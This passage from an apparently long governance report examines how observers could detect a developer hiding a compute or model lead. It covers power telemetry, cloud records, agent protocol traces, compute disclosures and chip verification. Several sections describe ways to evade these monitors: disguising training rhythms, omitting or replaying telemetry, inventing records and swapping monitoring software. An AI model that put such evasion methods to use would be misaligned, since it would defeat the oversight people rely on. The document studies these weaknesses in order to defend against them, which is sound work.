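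The same problem affects missed detections in the power-meter simulation. Each simulated run keeps roughly the same rhythm all day, and some rhythms are much easier to hide than others. If every five-minute window instead had an independent 27% chance of detection, the chance of missing all 12 windows in an hour would be about 2%. Under the best disguise, the method flagged at most 2% of windows (about six a day) in 15 of the 200 runs, compared with 1% (about three a day) at an innocent site. Kimpson and colleagues found 25 runs that their test would not flag however long the observer watched.

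Continuous monitoring also creates more chances for false alarms. Kimpson recorded one in 8.8 hours on a single GPU. At the same rate, a million GPUs would produce about 114,000 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, but a monitor for a whole fleet would have to combine signals from many chips before anyone was sent to investigate.

### Cloud providers as observers

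Telemetry is most promising when the suspected trainer is a customer using a cloud provider's chips. The provider controls the machines, so the customer can disguise the work but can't easily change the readings. GovAI's *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argued that providers could already use non-confidential data to tell whether a large job is training or inference and to estimate its compute use. Providers could also keep records for regulators, check what customers tell them, and help enforce rules.

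A customer might respond by dividing a run among several providers, so that each handles only a small part. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) compares this to splitting a large bank transaction into small ones to stay below a reporting limit. The parts could run one after another, each continuing from the last, or at the same time while exchanging updates.

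The proposed defence has two stages. First, providers compare each job with three thresholds: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of communication between machines. They treat a job above all three as training and a job above only one or two as "potentially training". Second, the providers or a regulator add up each customer's flagged jobs across all providers. The total includes jobs that run one after another and simultaneous jobs that exchange enough data. If the total exceeds the legal limit, or the combined speed is too high, the customer faces an inspection.

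Suppose a customer divides a run of 10^26 FLOP into 50 jobs of 2 × 10^24 each and spreads them equally among five providers. Each provider handles only 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10^24 for individual jobs when the legal limit is 10^26. That threshold would flag every job, and the providers' combined records would show the total.

The speed threshold makes it hard to escape inspection by using even smaller jobs. Seferis and Fist would set it so low that a customer who stayed below it would need at least three years to train a frontier model. For a 10^26 FLOP model, the threshold is about 10^18 operations a second, or roughly 2,600 H100 chips at 40% of their peak speed. Many honest customers rent more than that. Seferis and Fist accept the extra inspections because few companies can afford frontier training.

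Their case rests on assumptions, and they did not test the method on real cloud data. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, and that those providers know their customers and share records. They identify one way the method could fail: customers might learn to train the parts with hardly any data passing between them.

Rahman's simulation of distributed training makes that failure more plausible, since each site's internet traffic could stay below 40 megabits a second, or about 430 gigabytes a day. Seferis and Fist argue that a job that resembles training should exchange no data with the outside world, so regular transfers would look suspicious. A network carrier could hardly act on this, but a cloud provider could compare the timing of the transfers with chip activity.

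Seferis and Fist write that providers already have to verify who their customers are, but this may not be true in the United States. According to CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, US cloud providers have no binding duty to verify customers or to share that information with the government, though they probably know something about the largest ones. Carnegie Endowment (2026) described a bill in Congress that would extend export controls to remote use of chips. If the Commerce Department then issued rules, providers would have to check that buyers and end users were allowed to use the chips. These checks would identify some foreign customers, but would not show whether they are training models. Carnegie Endowment also presents the argument that cloud access should be left alone because Chinese companies' use of American clouds gives the US government a view of what they are doing.

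The second stage of Seferis and Fist's method could help detect a lead even if nobody has broken a rule. Anthropic rents most of its chips, so adding up its providers' records could give a much better estimate of its compute than public sources do. The records would leave gaps for companies such as Google and xAI, which own much of their hardware.

### What a correct reading leaves out

Suppose an observer with perfect readings learned that OpenAI used 30% of its 1.7 million H100-equivalents for training over one month. The largest training run possible that month would be about 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP, much lower than the limit of 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP that the observer would get from a chip count alone.

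The observer still wouldn't know whether those chips had trained one large model or run a thousand small experiments. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't determine which run produces a rhythm or how large that run is. Measuring total energy would help, but it sets only a weak limit on how much computation the chips could have done when the owner is trying to mislead the observer.

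The readings also wouldn't show how good the resulting model is or who may use it, because better training methods and tighter permissions don't necessarily change how much power the chips draw or how that draw varies over time.

Once training ends, the developer uses its lead through inference. An accurate classifier would label the secret model's chips as not training, just as it would label chips serving customers. A monitor designed to enforce limits on training would have no reason to investigate the secret model's chips.

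## What deployment traffic and compute accounts reveal

Every use of a model, even by the developer's own staff, takes up chip-hours and leaves traces in API logs, and often in cloud bills and agent messages.

Internal use can still take up very little of a large company's compute. Suppose 5,000 employees use a secret model with 100 billion weights, and each employee's agents process 100 million tokens a day. At 2 × 10^11 operations per token, that makes 10^23 operations a day. Inference often runs well below a chip's peak speed. At 10% of peak, an H100 would process about 500 tokens a second, so the work would occupy about 11,600 chips, or 0.7% of OpenAI's estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Three executives using the model at the same rate would need only seven chips. Agents that do research by themselves could use far more. To fill 10% of OpenAI's chips, they would have to process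 about 1.5 billion tokens a day for each employee.

A cloud bill doesn't necessarily show which model ran on the rented chips. UA.News' *Anthropic обязалась потратить до $567 млрд на вычислительные мощности*, a summary of a Fortune article, reports that Anthropic uses its own software to distribute work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Its providers could add up the chip-hours they billed, but they couldn't tell from the bills alone how many of those hours went to serving customers.

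The US rule of November 2026 on rented chips gives some providers a reason to keep better records, which would help an observer add up a foreign developer's rented compute. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, suppliers now need a licence to send chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. If a data centre doesn't answer questions about its customers, officials treat it as potentially in violation. The rule doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States, and ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce it.

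### One tool call and one delegated task

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for requests and replies. An MCP server is a small program that offers tools to agents, and a client is the part of the agent's software that communicates with the server. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and OpenAI adopted it the following March (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026, *From TCP/IP to MCP*). In December 2025 Anthropic donated it to a foundation it had set up with OpenAI, Google and others.

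Suppose an engineer asks an agent why a test failed, and the agent has to read a log file to find out. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) describes the sequence of a tool call, and *From Glue-Code to Protocols* (2025) names the two main requests, `tools/list` and `tools/call`.

| Step | What happens | Who else could record it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Discovery | The client sends `tools/list`, and the server returns the names and descriptions of its tools | The server's operator |
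| 2. Choice | The agent's software sends the engineer's question and the tool descriptions to the model, which picks the file-reading tool | The company serving the model, which sees the account, the time and the number of tokens |
| 3. Call | The client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and the file to read | The server's operator, and any gateway the employer has placed in between |
| 4. Work | The server reads the file and returns its contents | The operator of the system that holds the file |
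| 5. Answer | The agent's software sends the contents to the model, which answers or picks another tool | The company serving the model |

How much a network carrier could see depends on where the MCP server runs. *AgentBound* (2025) explains that it can run on the agent's own machine or remotely. If the server is remote, a carrier could record the time, addresses and amount of data in steps 1, 3 and 4, though encryption would normally hide the content. If the server is local, those messages pass between two programs on one computer and never reach a network.

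Software on the computer where AI agents run could detect them. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which is about finding unauthorised agents on company machines, describes a running agent as a group of linked processes: the main program, its MCP servers, and the command lines and browsers they control. Configuration files show that an agent is installed even when it isn't running. An employer can install a detector on its staff's machines, but an outside observer can't install one at an AI developer.

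Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, handles work that one agent passes to another. Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, describe its main parts. Suppose the engineer's agent wants another agent, which manages the company's chips, to rerun an experiment:

1. The second agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its capabilities, skills and network address. Anyone who can reach the card can copy it.
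2. The first agent reads the card and decides that the second can do the job. If it consults a model to decide, the company serving the model can log that request.
3. The first agent sends the task to the address on the card. A carrier between them could record the time and size of the message, and a gateway that decrypts it could record the task itself.
4. The agents exchange messages until the second one returns a result. An optional extension gives related messages a shared identifier, so that somebody with access to them could link them.

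A message of a few hundred words could start a job on one chip or on 10,000, so the volume of agent messages is a poor measure of how much compute the agents are using. If a developer had a secret lead, every "who else" in the table would be the developer itself.

### What the protocols leave out

Even an observer who obtained these messages couldn't rely on the protocols to provide a trustworthy history. Kang and Diponegoro checked the specifications of five agent protocols for six features that a group of agents would need to make decisions under supervision: membership, structured argument, voting, a record of dissent, referral to a human, and an audit trail. They gave two points for full support of a feature and one for partial support. No protocol got more than 2 of the 12 possible points, and none supported voting, recorded dissent or referral to a human at all.

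The audit trail matters most here. MCP got one point for it because tool calls produce structured replies, and A2A got none. MCP doesn't require a log that would reveal later changes, or guarantee that anyone could replay what happened. Only ERC-8004, a draft standard for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain, has a tamper-evident history, which the blockchain provides.

These scores cover only what the specifications contain, and companies can build more on top of them. Amazon's agent platform, for example, keeps its own audit log. A2A also allows extensions, so developers could add the missing functions, and Kang and Diponegoro think the gap could narrow significantly within six to twelve months. But they were asking how agents should govern themselves, and an observer couldn't tell from a perfect score on all six counts whether the agents were running on a model that nobody else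 had.

### What 177,000 tools measure

The largest study of agent tools, *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), used public listings instead of messages. It collected MCP servers from the code-sharing site GitHub and from Smithery, a directory of such servers. A language model checked 73,338 candidates and kept 19,388 that were real servers with clearly described tools. Together they offered 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

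The model then sorted the tools into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something, for example by editing a file or sending money. When 14 people each checked 100 tools, they agreed with the model's choice 81% of the time. To estimate use, Stein counted monthly downloads from two large software registries, which had data for 3,854 of the servers, or about a fifth.

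Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads to 65% over the 16 months. Coding agents also began to build tools for other agents, and the share of new servers with signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. About half of the downloads came from the United States, but the location data covered only 528 servers, and the paper gives China's share as about 5% in one place and 11% in another.

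These numbers measure adoption by treating each download as an installation. The registries don't record whether an agent ever calls the tool. Ten thousand downloads might come from 10,000 curious developers or from one company that installs the tool on each new virtual machine. The count also leaves out private copies and many servers that run remotely. Stein warns that the count may mostly show which tools developers are trying out.

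The tools also don't reveal how strong the model using them is. MCP is designed so that the same tool works with many models, and an old, cheap model may make far more tool calls than a secret one. Stein's sample includes only public tools, while a developer's best model would probably use private ones. That model might even write its own tools as it works, so better agents could lead to fewer public tools.

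Traffic to public models has a similar problem, because it depends on how many chips a company sets aside for customers. Anthropic has said that customer demand exceeds its compute. If such a company moved chips from customers to a secret model, its public traffic would fall, and an observer who treated traffic as a measure of capability would conclude that the company was falling behind.

Stein's method is better suited to tracking how quickly an ability spreads. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, about four months before Anthropic offered one in its own product and eight months before OpenAI did. Public listings could therefore help estimate how long a lead will last once other developers start copying the ability.

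### Apollo Research's case that power could grow unseen

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, by the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that internal deployment could let a company accumulate power without outsiders noticing. A company's most advanced model exists inside the company first, where it can do AI research, the scarcest and most valuable work. Better research produces a better model, which speeds up research again, so the company furthest ahead is best placed to extend its lead. It also has a reason to release less, because a public model would help its competitors. If this continued long enough, a few people could have AI powerful enough to disrupt democratic institutions before anyone outside understood how capable it was.

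This scenario is built from incentives, and one of them also works against it, because companies earn money for chips by selling access to models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year, more than twice its annualized revenue in the second quarter of 2026. A company with such bills could hardly stop selling models, and outsiders would notice at once if it did. But Apollo's argument doesn't require it to stop, because the company could keep its newest model to itself and sell last year's, as long as the older model sold well enough.

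The word "unseen" can be tested against what a company can't easily avoid leaving behind.

Compute spending provides the clearest evidence. Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its stock-market listing shows that it spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. At most 27% of that went to serving paying customers, compared with 44% a year earlier. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, went to training, research and internal use, almost five times as much as in the same period of 2025.

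Outsiders can see that most of the compute isn't serving customers, but not how it is divided among training runs, experiments and staff use, because the estimate combines them in one figure. Anthropic has also made its models more efficient, so it needs fewer chips to serve the same number of customers, which is an innocent explanation for the falling customer share.

Procurement gives earlier notice, because suppliers have to know about contracts years before the chips arrive. UA.News puts Anthropic's commitments for future compute and infrastructure at $542 billion to $567 billion, including capacity that won't be available until 2028 to 2031. It also lists deals with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion. Contracts of this size are hard to keep quiet. They set an upper limit on what a company could do with its future chips but don't commit it to any particular use. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026)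 say in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that the company hasn't disclosed how much it pays each of its three main cloud partners or filed its contracts to buy computing power from them. They want the US Securities and Exchange Commission to ask for more disclosure.

Staffing is the weakest of the three indicators. If AI systems do more of the research, a company might publish and release as much as before while hiring fewer researchers, which could show up in job advertisements or staff numbers. Suppose a company's research compute grows fivefold while its research staff doubles. Each researcher then has two and a half times as much compute. That could be because agents run most of the experiments, but it could equally be because people run the same number of experiments on larger models. Nobody seems to have tested staffing as an indicator.

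Internal deployment therefore does leave a trace, since the spending runs to billions of dollars, and Apollo's claim is wrong if it means otherwise. A narrower version of the claim holds, because outsiders can see the spending but can't tell an ordinary research programme from a runaway one. They can see Anthropic's spending only because the company decided to sell shares. OpenAI has filed its papers confidentially, and a company with no plans to list its shares needn't publish such accounts.

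Apollo recommends that companies tell selected government agencies what their internal models can do, and suggests that governments might offer energy and better security in return. This offer would suit a company that is short of electricity, but would appeal less to one that valued secrecy more.

### Open sources

*Signals in the Noise* has the most systematic list of public traces. It reports interviews with 14 specialists in AI security, open-source intelligence and related fields, and rates 12 traces by how feasible they are to collect and how much they would reveal. Because the paper is about AI systems that escape human control, several of the best traces don't apply to a company that keeps a strong model to itself.

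Two of the paper's highest-rated traces come from watching how an AI system behaves: conversations that users publish, and a mismatch between a system's great skill and its trivial goal. Neither exists for a model that the public can't use.

The paper also calls traffic to the companies that run frontier models the most reliable detection point currently available, because an escaped agent has to send its requests to one of a few large providers. But a developer's own agents can send their requests to its own chips without crossing a public network. The paper is inconsistent about who can watch traffic to the providers. It says that monitoring it needs no privileged access, but later notes that cloud providers and API vendors are the ones who can see such traces.

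Procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings carry over better. The paper rates both these and public code high for feasibility and medium for value. The researchers are interested in code that contains leaked passwords or signs of unauthorised agents, but a developer's public code might also mention a model it hasn't announced. That would show that the name exists, though the model might be an abandoned experiment. The researchers say that nobody has validated their framework on a real incident, because none has been confirmed, and that open sources alone can't give real-time or highly confident warnings.

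Environmental reports are a newer public source. In November 2026, companies that do at least a billion dollars of business in California had to report their greenhouse-gas emissions, including those from the electricity they use. Marketplace's *California wants receipts on AI’s impact on climate change* (2026) says that about 2,500 firms are covered, among them OpenAI and Anthropic, which had never published such a report. A researcher quoted in the article points out that technology companies' existing environmental reports don't list AI separately. A federal court blocked the more detailed reports on suppliers' emissions that were due in 2027. Those might have helped monitor developers that rent their chips, since the electricity they use may appear in the chip owner's figures.

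Released models can also contain evidence of the hardware behind them. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which suggests that six leading models from four Chinese laboratories carry the fingerprint of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Those laboratories could have obtained the chips only by renting or smuggling them. Such analysis could reveal hidden capacity after the fact, but the observer needs the model to carry it out.

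### A published account of compute

A company could remove much of this guesswork by publishing how it uses its chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a system for this, called verified compute allocation disclosures, as part of a plan to slow AI research. Companies would first prove how much compute they use to make AI more capable, then shift some of it to other uses. The disclosures would be useful to someone looking for a secret lead even if no company agreed to shift its compute.

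The proposal has four steps:

1. **Log every job.** The company records the chip-hours, chip type, time and user of everything it runs. For inference it also records the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training. If an internal agent starts a research job, the agent's entry points to that job. Transcripts are kept too, unless the company has promised not to retain the data.
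2. **Sort and add up.** The company converts different chips into a common unit. People and AI classifiers then decide which jobs help make AI more capable. That covers experiments, training, preparing data, and any internal inference that supports them. The company also estimates how many chips stood idle.
3. **Publish.** Perhaps every two weeks, the company releases the shares, its method and an estimated error rate. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it has classed as not improving capabilities.
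4. **Verify.** An outside auditor checks the account.

Dean and Larsen give two invented examples, one for a company moving at full speed and one for a company that has slowed down.

| Use of compute | Full speed | Slowed down |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, where the output later feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
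| Research and development that improves capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The full-speed example resembles Anthropic's accounts, in which at least 66% of compute spending went to training, research and internal use. But this table doesn't show how much the company's staff use its best model. Dean and Larsen define internal inference and would log it separately, but their example divides it between the two research rows. Internal inference should have its own row to help detect a lead, preferably broken down by model. The log in step 1 would already contain the figures.

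*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* also argues that the basic version isn't robust enough, and that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to mislead the auditors. That figure is an estimate based on argument, for a system that nobody has built. In the blog version, which has the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they published quickly and aren't very confident in any given detail.

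If the estimate is right and means six percentage points of all compute, the error for a company with 1.7 million H100-equivalents would be about 102,000 chips. That is almost nine times the 11,600 chips that would serve 5,000 employees in the example at the start of this section. But the account would still reveal a large change. If a company reported that internal inference had risen from 10% to 40% of its compute, the true rise would be at least 18 points even if each figure were off by six points.

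The estimate also depends on auditors finding all the compute. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, divides their work into checking that the chips they can see do what the company claims and checking that there are no others. He adds that a company could do its research through its own public service or a competitor's, where it would look like ordinary customer traffic. An auditor would therefore have to identify the customer as well as count the chips. The company could also forge its logs, and both proposals rely on outside verification to catch this.

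Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures into the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 law requires of large developers, and later into financial reports, where false statements carry heavier penalties. That could work for companies that want investors or a reputation for honesty, but not for a foreign government's laboratory. The disclosures would be most useful for comparing companies if all the leading ones published at the same time.

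### Indicators of a growing internal lead

The two most direct indicators of an internal lead are a rise in the share of inference that is internal and a widening gap between a company's internal and released models. An observer could measure this gap as the time between first staff use and public release, or as the difference between the two models' scores on the same test. The other indicators in the table are weaker evidence but easier to get.

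| Indicator | What it would suggest | An innocent explanation | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal inference takes a rising share of compute | AI systems do more of the company's research | A large round of model testing, or fewer customers | The developer; auditors, if it admits them |
| The gap between internal and released models widens | Staff have abilities that customers don't | Longer safety testing before release | The developer, its staff and any embedded evaluators |
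| Spending on research compute grows faster than spending on customers | More effort goes into unreleased models | Serving each customer has become cheaper | The developer; investors, once it publishes accounts |
| The company orders far more chips than its sales seem to justify | It plans a large internal programme | It expects sales to grow, or fears a shortage | Chip suppliers, cloud providers and lenders |
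| Public traffic stays level while total compute grows | New chips are doing internal work | The chips aren't installed yet, or customers have left | The developer, cloud marketplaces and network carriers |
| Research output rises without new hiring | Agents are replacing researchers | Contractors, or AI tools that every competitor also has | The developer; partly anyone who follows its publications and job advertisements |
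| Internal agents start more research jobs without a person's request | Research is becoming automated | Routine software tests that run on a schedule | The developer |
| An unknown model's name appears in public code | An unreleased model exists | A placeholder or an abandoned experiment | Anyone who searches |

Five of these signs appearing at once may have one cause, so they are not necessarily five separate pieces of evidence. A company that starts an unusually large training run will order more chips, spend more on research and have fewer chips left for customers, and its public traffic may stop growing, even if no AI system has taken over research. The best way to distinguish such a run from automated research is to look at internal inference, which an ordinary pre-training run would not raise much. Reinforcement learning would raise it, because Dean and Larsen count a model's practice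 attempts during training as internal inference. An auditor would need to separate those attempts from the work that agents do for staff before drawing conclusions from the total.

A wide gap between a company's internal and released models doesn't prove that the company is ahead, since its competitors may be holding back equally good models.

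## When the evidence may be hidden or faked

A developer that wants to hide its lead has a reason to falsify the evidence, and it holds most of the records an observer would want. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips, and the law requires it to send an observer telemetry and job records for all of them. If it secretly trains a model on 10,000 of those chips, it could mislead the observer in five ways.

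| Form of falsification | What the developer does | What the observer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Leaves the 10,000 chips, or their jobs, out of its records | A true but incomplete account |
| Alteration | Changes real readings so that training looks like inference | Readings from the right chips with the wrong values |
| Replay | Sends readings from last week, when the chips were serving customers | Genuine readings from the wrong time |
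| Invention | Writes records of customer requests that never happened | Evidence of work that nobody did |
| Compromise of the monitor | Replaces the monitoring software with a version that calls everything inference | A false verdict based on true readings |

Falsification changes only the evidence, so the training can continue at full speed. The disguises that researchers tried on their classifiers usually slow the training down, because they change the training itself.

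### Signs of a lead that doesn't exist

An actor can also fake a lead. A company might exaggerate its computing power to attract investors, and a state might do so to deter a rival. A competitor could plant false evidence that another company is ahead, hoping that a regulator will investigate that company or a government will restrict its access to chips.

Some evidence is much easier to fake than other evidence. Anyone can put an invented model name into public code or give a journalist a false figure. Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's chips relies partly on a memo by OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic and so isn't a neutral source, even if the memo is accurate. Faking a 100-megawatt data centre would require installing real cooling equipment and producing real heat. A company could run meaningless calculations to make its chips look busy, but it would still have to buy the chips.

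An observer can test a company's claim to have an exceptional model for finding software flaws by asking it to find some. This kind of test can't confirm a company's denial that it has such a model, because the company could hand over a weaker one. An innocent company has the same difficulty if someone plants evidence that it has a secret model, and it may have to open its records to show that it doesn't.

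### Three guarantees behind a trustworthy reading

Rahman and Tajdari, whose classifier relies on honest readings, list three guarantees that an observer would need if the suspect runs the hardware:

1. **Protected counters.** The monitoring program reads the counters by a route that the owner's software can't interfere with.
2. **An authenticated channel.** The chip signs its readings with a key built into the hardware, so nobody can substitute another chip's readings on the way. The observer also sends a fresh random number with each request, which the chip has to include in its signed reply. An old reply would contain the wrong number.
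3. **Verified monitoring software.** The hardware checks that the monitoring program and its classifier are the approved versions before they run.

Protected counters guard against altered or invented data, the authenticated channel guards against replayed data, and verified software guards against a compromised monitor. None of these measures would reveal a chip the owner never declared.

As long as the signing key is still secret, a valid signature proves which device sent a reading and that nobody has changed the reading since, but not that the device measured all the work. In the example, 90,000 chips could send validly signed readings of ordinary inference while the other 10,000 trained the secret model.

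Baker and colleagues draw the same distinction for certificates in which a chip attests that a particular model came from particular code and data. Each certificate may be authentic, but the collection is comprehensive only if the chip's owner can't delete certificates or avoid making them. A limited version is already available as open-source software. The comprehensive version that Baker and colleagues outline is still a proposal, and it would depend on start-up software that the owner can't disable.

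### What a normal report is worth

A "normal" report from a monitor is less reassuring if it could be forged. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a company has a secret lead. Suppose also that an honest monitor reports "normal" for 95% of companies without a secret lead and for 10% of companies with one.

Out of 1,000 such companies, 900 have no secret lead, and the monitor reports 855 of them as normal. It also reports 10 of the 100 companies with a secret lead as normal. After a normal report, the probability of a secret lead is therefore 10 out of 865, or 1.2%.

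Now suppose that a company with a secret lead can forge a normal report half the time. Of the 100 such companies, 50 succeed in forging one, and the honest monitor misses five of the others. The probability after a normal report is now 55 out of 910, or 6.0%. In general,

P(lead | normal) = pq / (pq + (1 − p)s), where q = g + (1 − g)m

Here p is the probability before the report, s is the share of innocent companies that get a normal report, m is the share of secret leads that an honest monitor misses, and g is the share of secret leads for which forgery succeeds.

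If forgery always succeeds, the formula gives 10.5%. This is slightly more than the original 10% because innocent companies occasionally set off an alarm, while forgers never do. A careful forger would let an alarm through 5% of the time, as often as an innocent company sets one off, and the report would then carry no information.

Planted signs mainly make alarms less informative. The last row of the table assumes someone plants convincing signs against 20% of the innocent companies.

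| Situation | Probability of a secret lead after a normal report | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Honest evidence | 1.2% | 67% |
| Forgery succeeds half the time | 6.0% | 50% |
| Forgery always succeeds | 10.5% | 0% |
| Planted signs against 20% of innocent companies | 1.4% | 29% |

When forgery is common, a better classifier hardly helps. If forgery succeeds half the time, a classifier that never misses a concentration in genuine evidence only lowers the probability of a concentration after a normal report from 6.0% to 5.5%. Keeping the original classifier and halving the success rate of forgery lowers it to 3.7%. An observer should then spend money on protecting the evidence before improving the analysis.

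### Sensors outside the owner's control

An observer can make forgery harder by measuring the chips with its own equipment. Gargiulo and Kulp, who clamped a probe around a GPU's power cables, point out that software can invent or replay telemetry, but that an owner can fool an external probe only by changing how the chip works. Such changes slowed training in all their tests. A working system would need access to the building, probably continuous supervision on site, and protection for the probe.

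An independent meter can also expose false telemetry without showing what the chips are computing. On a small scale, Rahman and Tajdari used a smart plug to validate a desktop GPU's power readings during 49 workloads. An observer could compare a whole site's electricity use with the total its chips report. If a developer claimed that 10,000 of its 100,000 chips were idle when those chips were training a model, the site would use several megawatts more than the reports could explain. But if it claimed that those chips were serving customers, the totals might agree.

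### Testing a chip with timed problems

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, studied a harder case, in which the observer can trust neither the GPU nor the host computer that controls it. They write that even Nvidia's H100 has no built-in sealed log, and that someone with full control of the host can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters. In their method, the observer therefore sends the chip a problem and checks the answer instead of relying on the chip's own readings. The observer also measures how long the answer took, because a chip that is busy with other work takes longer.

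They tried four kinds of problem. Three of them load different parts of the chip with calculations, including the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in language models. The other tests memory:

1. The observer stores 60 gigabytes of random data in the chip's own memory.
2. At an unpredictable moment, the observer sends a fresh random number.
3. The chip has to combine that number with the stored data and return the result.
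4. The observer checks the result and the delay.

When the data had moved from an H100's memory to the host's slower memory, the reply took over 350 milliseconds longer. A language model with 72 billion parameters was too large to fit beside the data, so running it pushed some of the data out and noticeably delayed the reply. The owner could keep the data in place and pass the test, but the model would then run much more slowly.

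This is good evidence that an observer can learn something from a chip without trusting its software. The method isn't yet a detector, because Monfared and colleagues set no alarm threshold and measured no detection or false-alarm rates. They tested it against inference but not training. The timing also doesn't prove which individual chip produced the response, since another GPU of the same model could give the same result.

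The memory test would suit an agreement to leave certain chips idle or use them only for small models. It would be less useful for finding a secret lead. The test takes up most of a chip's memory, so a slow reply would show that a large model was running, but a leading developer's chips are normally busy and the developer would readily admit to running one.

### Re-running a sample of the work

An observer who wants to know what the chips were used for can ask the owner for an account of the work, then repeat part of the work to check the account. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed the original version of this method to check compliance with rules on large training runs. That version assumes the owner would break the rules only if the violation could stay hidden.

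1. Protected firmware in each chip occasionally saves a copy of the model weights in the chip's memory.
2. For every training run, the owner keeps a transcript with the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, read their logs, and ask for the transcript that explains each saved copy.
4. The inspectors and the owner repeat parts of the training and check that they get matching weights.

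Governments would also track new chips from the factory so that an owner couldn't keep some out of the sample. An undeclared training run would leave saved weights that match no transcript, and an invented transcript should not reproduce the weights that a real chip saved. Inspectors could work with cryptographic fingerprints of the weights and data, so the owner wouldn't have to reveal its trade secrets.

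The inspectors wouldn't need to examine many chips. If a share v of the chips took part in a secret run and the inspectors choose k chips at random, the chance that they miss it is about

(1 − v)^k

Inspectors would need to check about 510 of OpenAI's estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents to have a 95% chance of finding a run that uses 10,000 of them. For a run on 100,000, about 50 would be enough. This assumes that the logs are genuine, that every chip in the run has saved some of its weights, and that the owner can't predict which chips the inspectors will choose.

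Shavit's proposal would also help measure a lead, because inspectors could learn more than how many operations a training run used. They could also learn how much reinforcement learning it included and how well the finished model does on benchmarks, so they wouldn't have to guess an unreleased model's quality from the chips used to train it. But they would need a legal right to inspect the company, and Shavit warns that many chips already in use lack the necessary security features.

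According to Baker and colleagues, an owner might be able to construct a record that passes the test without doing the training it describes. They list detecting such records as an open research problem. Re-running also checks only the work that the owner has declared, so they suggest combining it with physical sensors. If the declared jobs seem unnecessarily slow, or the chips use more power than those jobs require, the owner may be running something else.

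More recent designs try to avoid relying on the owner's chips. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a system that rival states could use and that engineers could quickly add to existing data centres. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains the procedure. Devices on the network record commitments, which are cryptographic fingerprints that fix a message's content without revealing it, and the owner keeps the messages. The inspectors later choose some messages at random, and the owner has to enter them into a secure computer that checks them and releases only an agreed answer. If the owner changed a message after sending it, its fingerprint would no longer match the recorded one. To guard against faulty or dishonest equipment, the two sides would repeat calculations, compare the results, and physically monitor the machines.

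*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* adds a limit on what undeclared work could achieve. All traffic from the owner's computers passes through the inspectors' device. The owner then has to show that a permitted calculation on the recorded inputs predicts a randomly chosen output well. The better the prediction, the less room remains in the output for the results of secret work. This could help against a secret model, because its owner eventually wants to get its answers out of the data centre.

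A zero-knowledge proof would go further, since it lets somebody prove that a calculation was correct without revealing the data. But *Zero knowledge verification frontier AI training* reports that earlier zero-knowledge systems could handle models of only about 13 billion parameters, and covered inference or light fine-tuning but not full training. The network-based designs are also at an early stage. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes its design as a first outline that needs criticism on paper before anyone tries to defeat it in a laboratory.

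### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues combine many of these methods into six layers. Each layer would have to show whether the declared work happened as described, whether it has the required properties, whether the known data centres did anything else, and whether there are any hidden data centres. In principle, a complete layer could show all four by itself.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness | State of development |
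|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip signs a record of its work | Somebody may break the chip's security | Basic features are on sale; a complete record is only a proposal |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips | Capturing all of it would require redesigned hardware | Proposed |
| Physical sensors and re-running | Meters estimate how much work the chips did, and inspectors repeat part of it | Wide margins of error, and records built to pass the test | Sensors tested on single chips; the full system is only a proposal |
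| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Perhaps only a few loyal people know | Established in other fields |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Staff may lie convincingly | Established in other fields |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted communications | Other countries can't easily check the findings | Already in operation |

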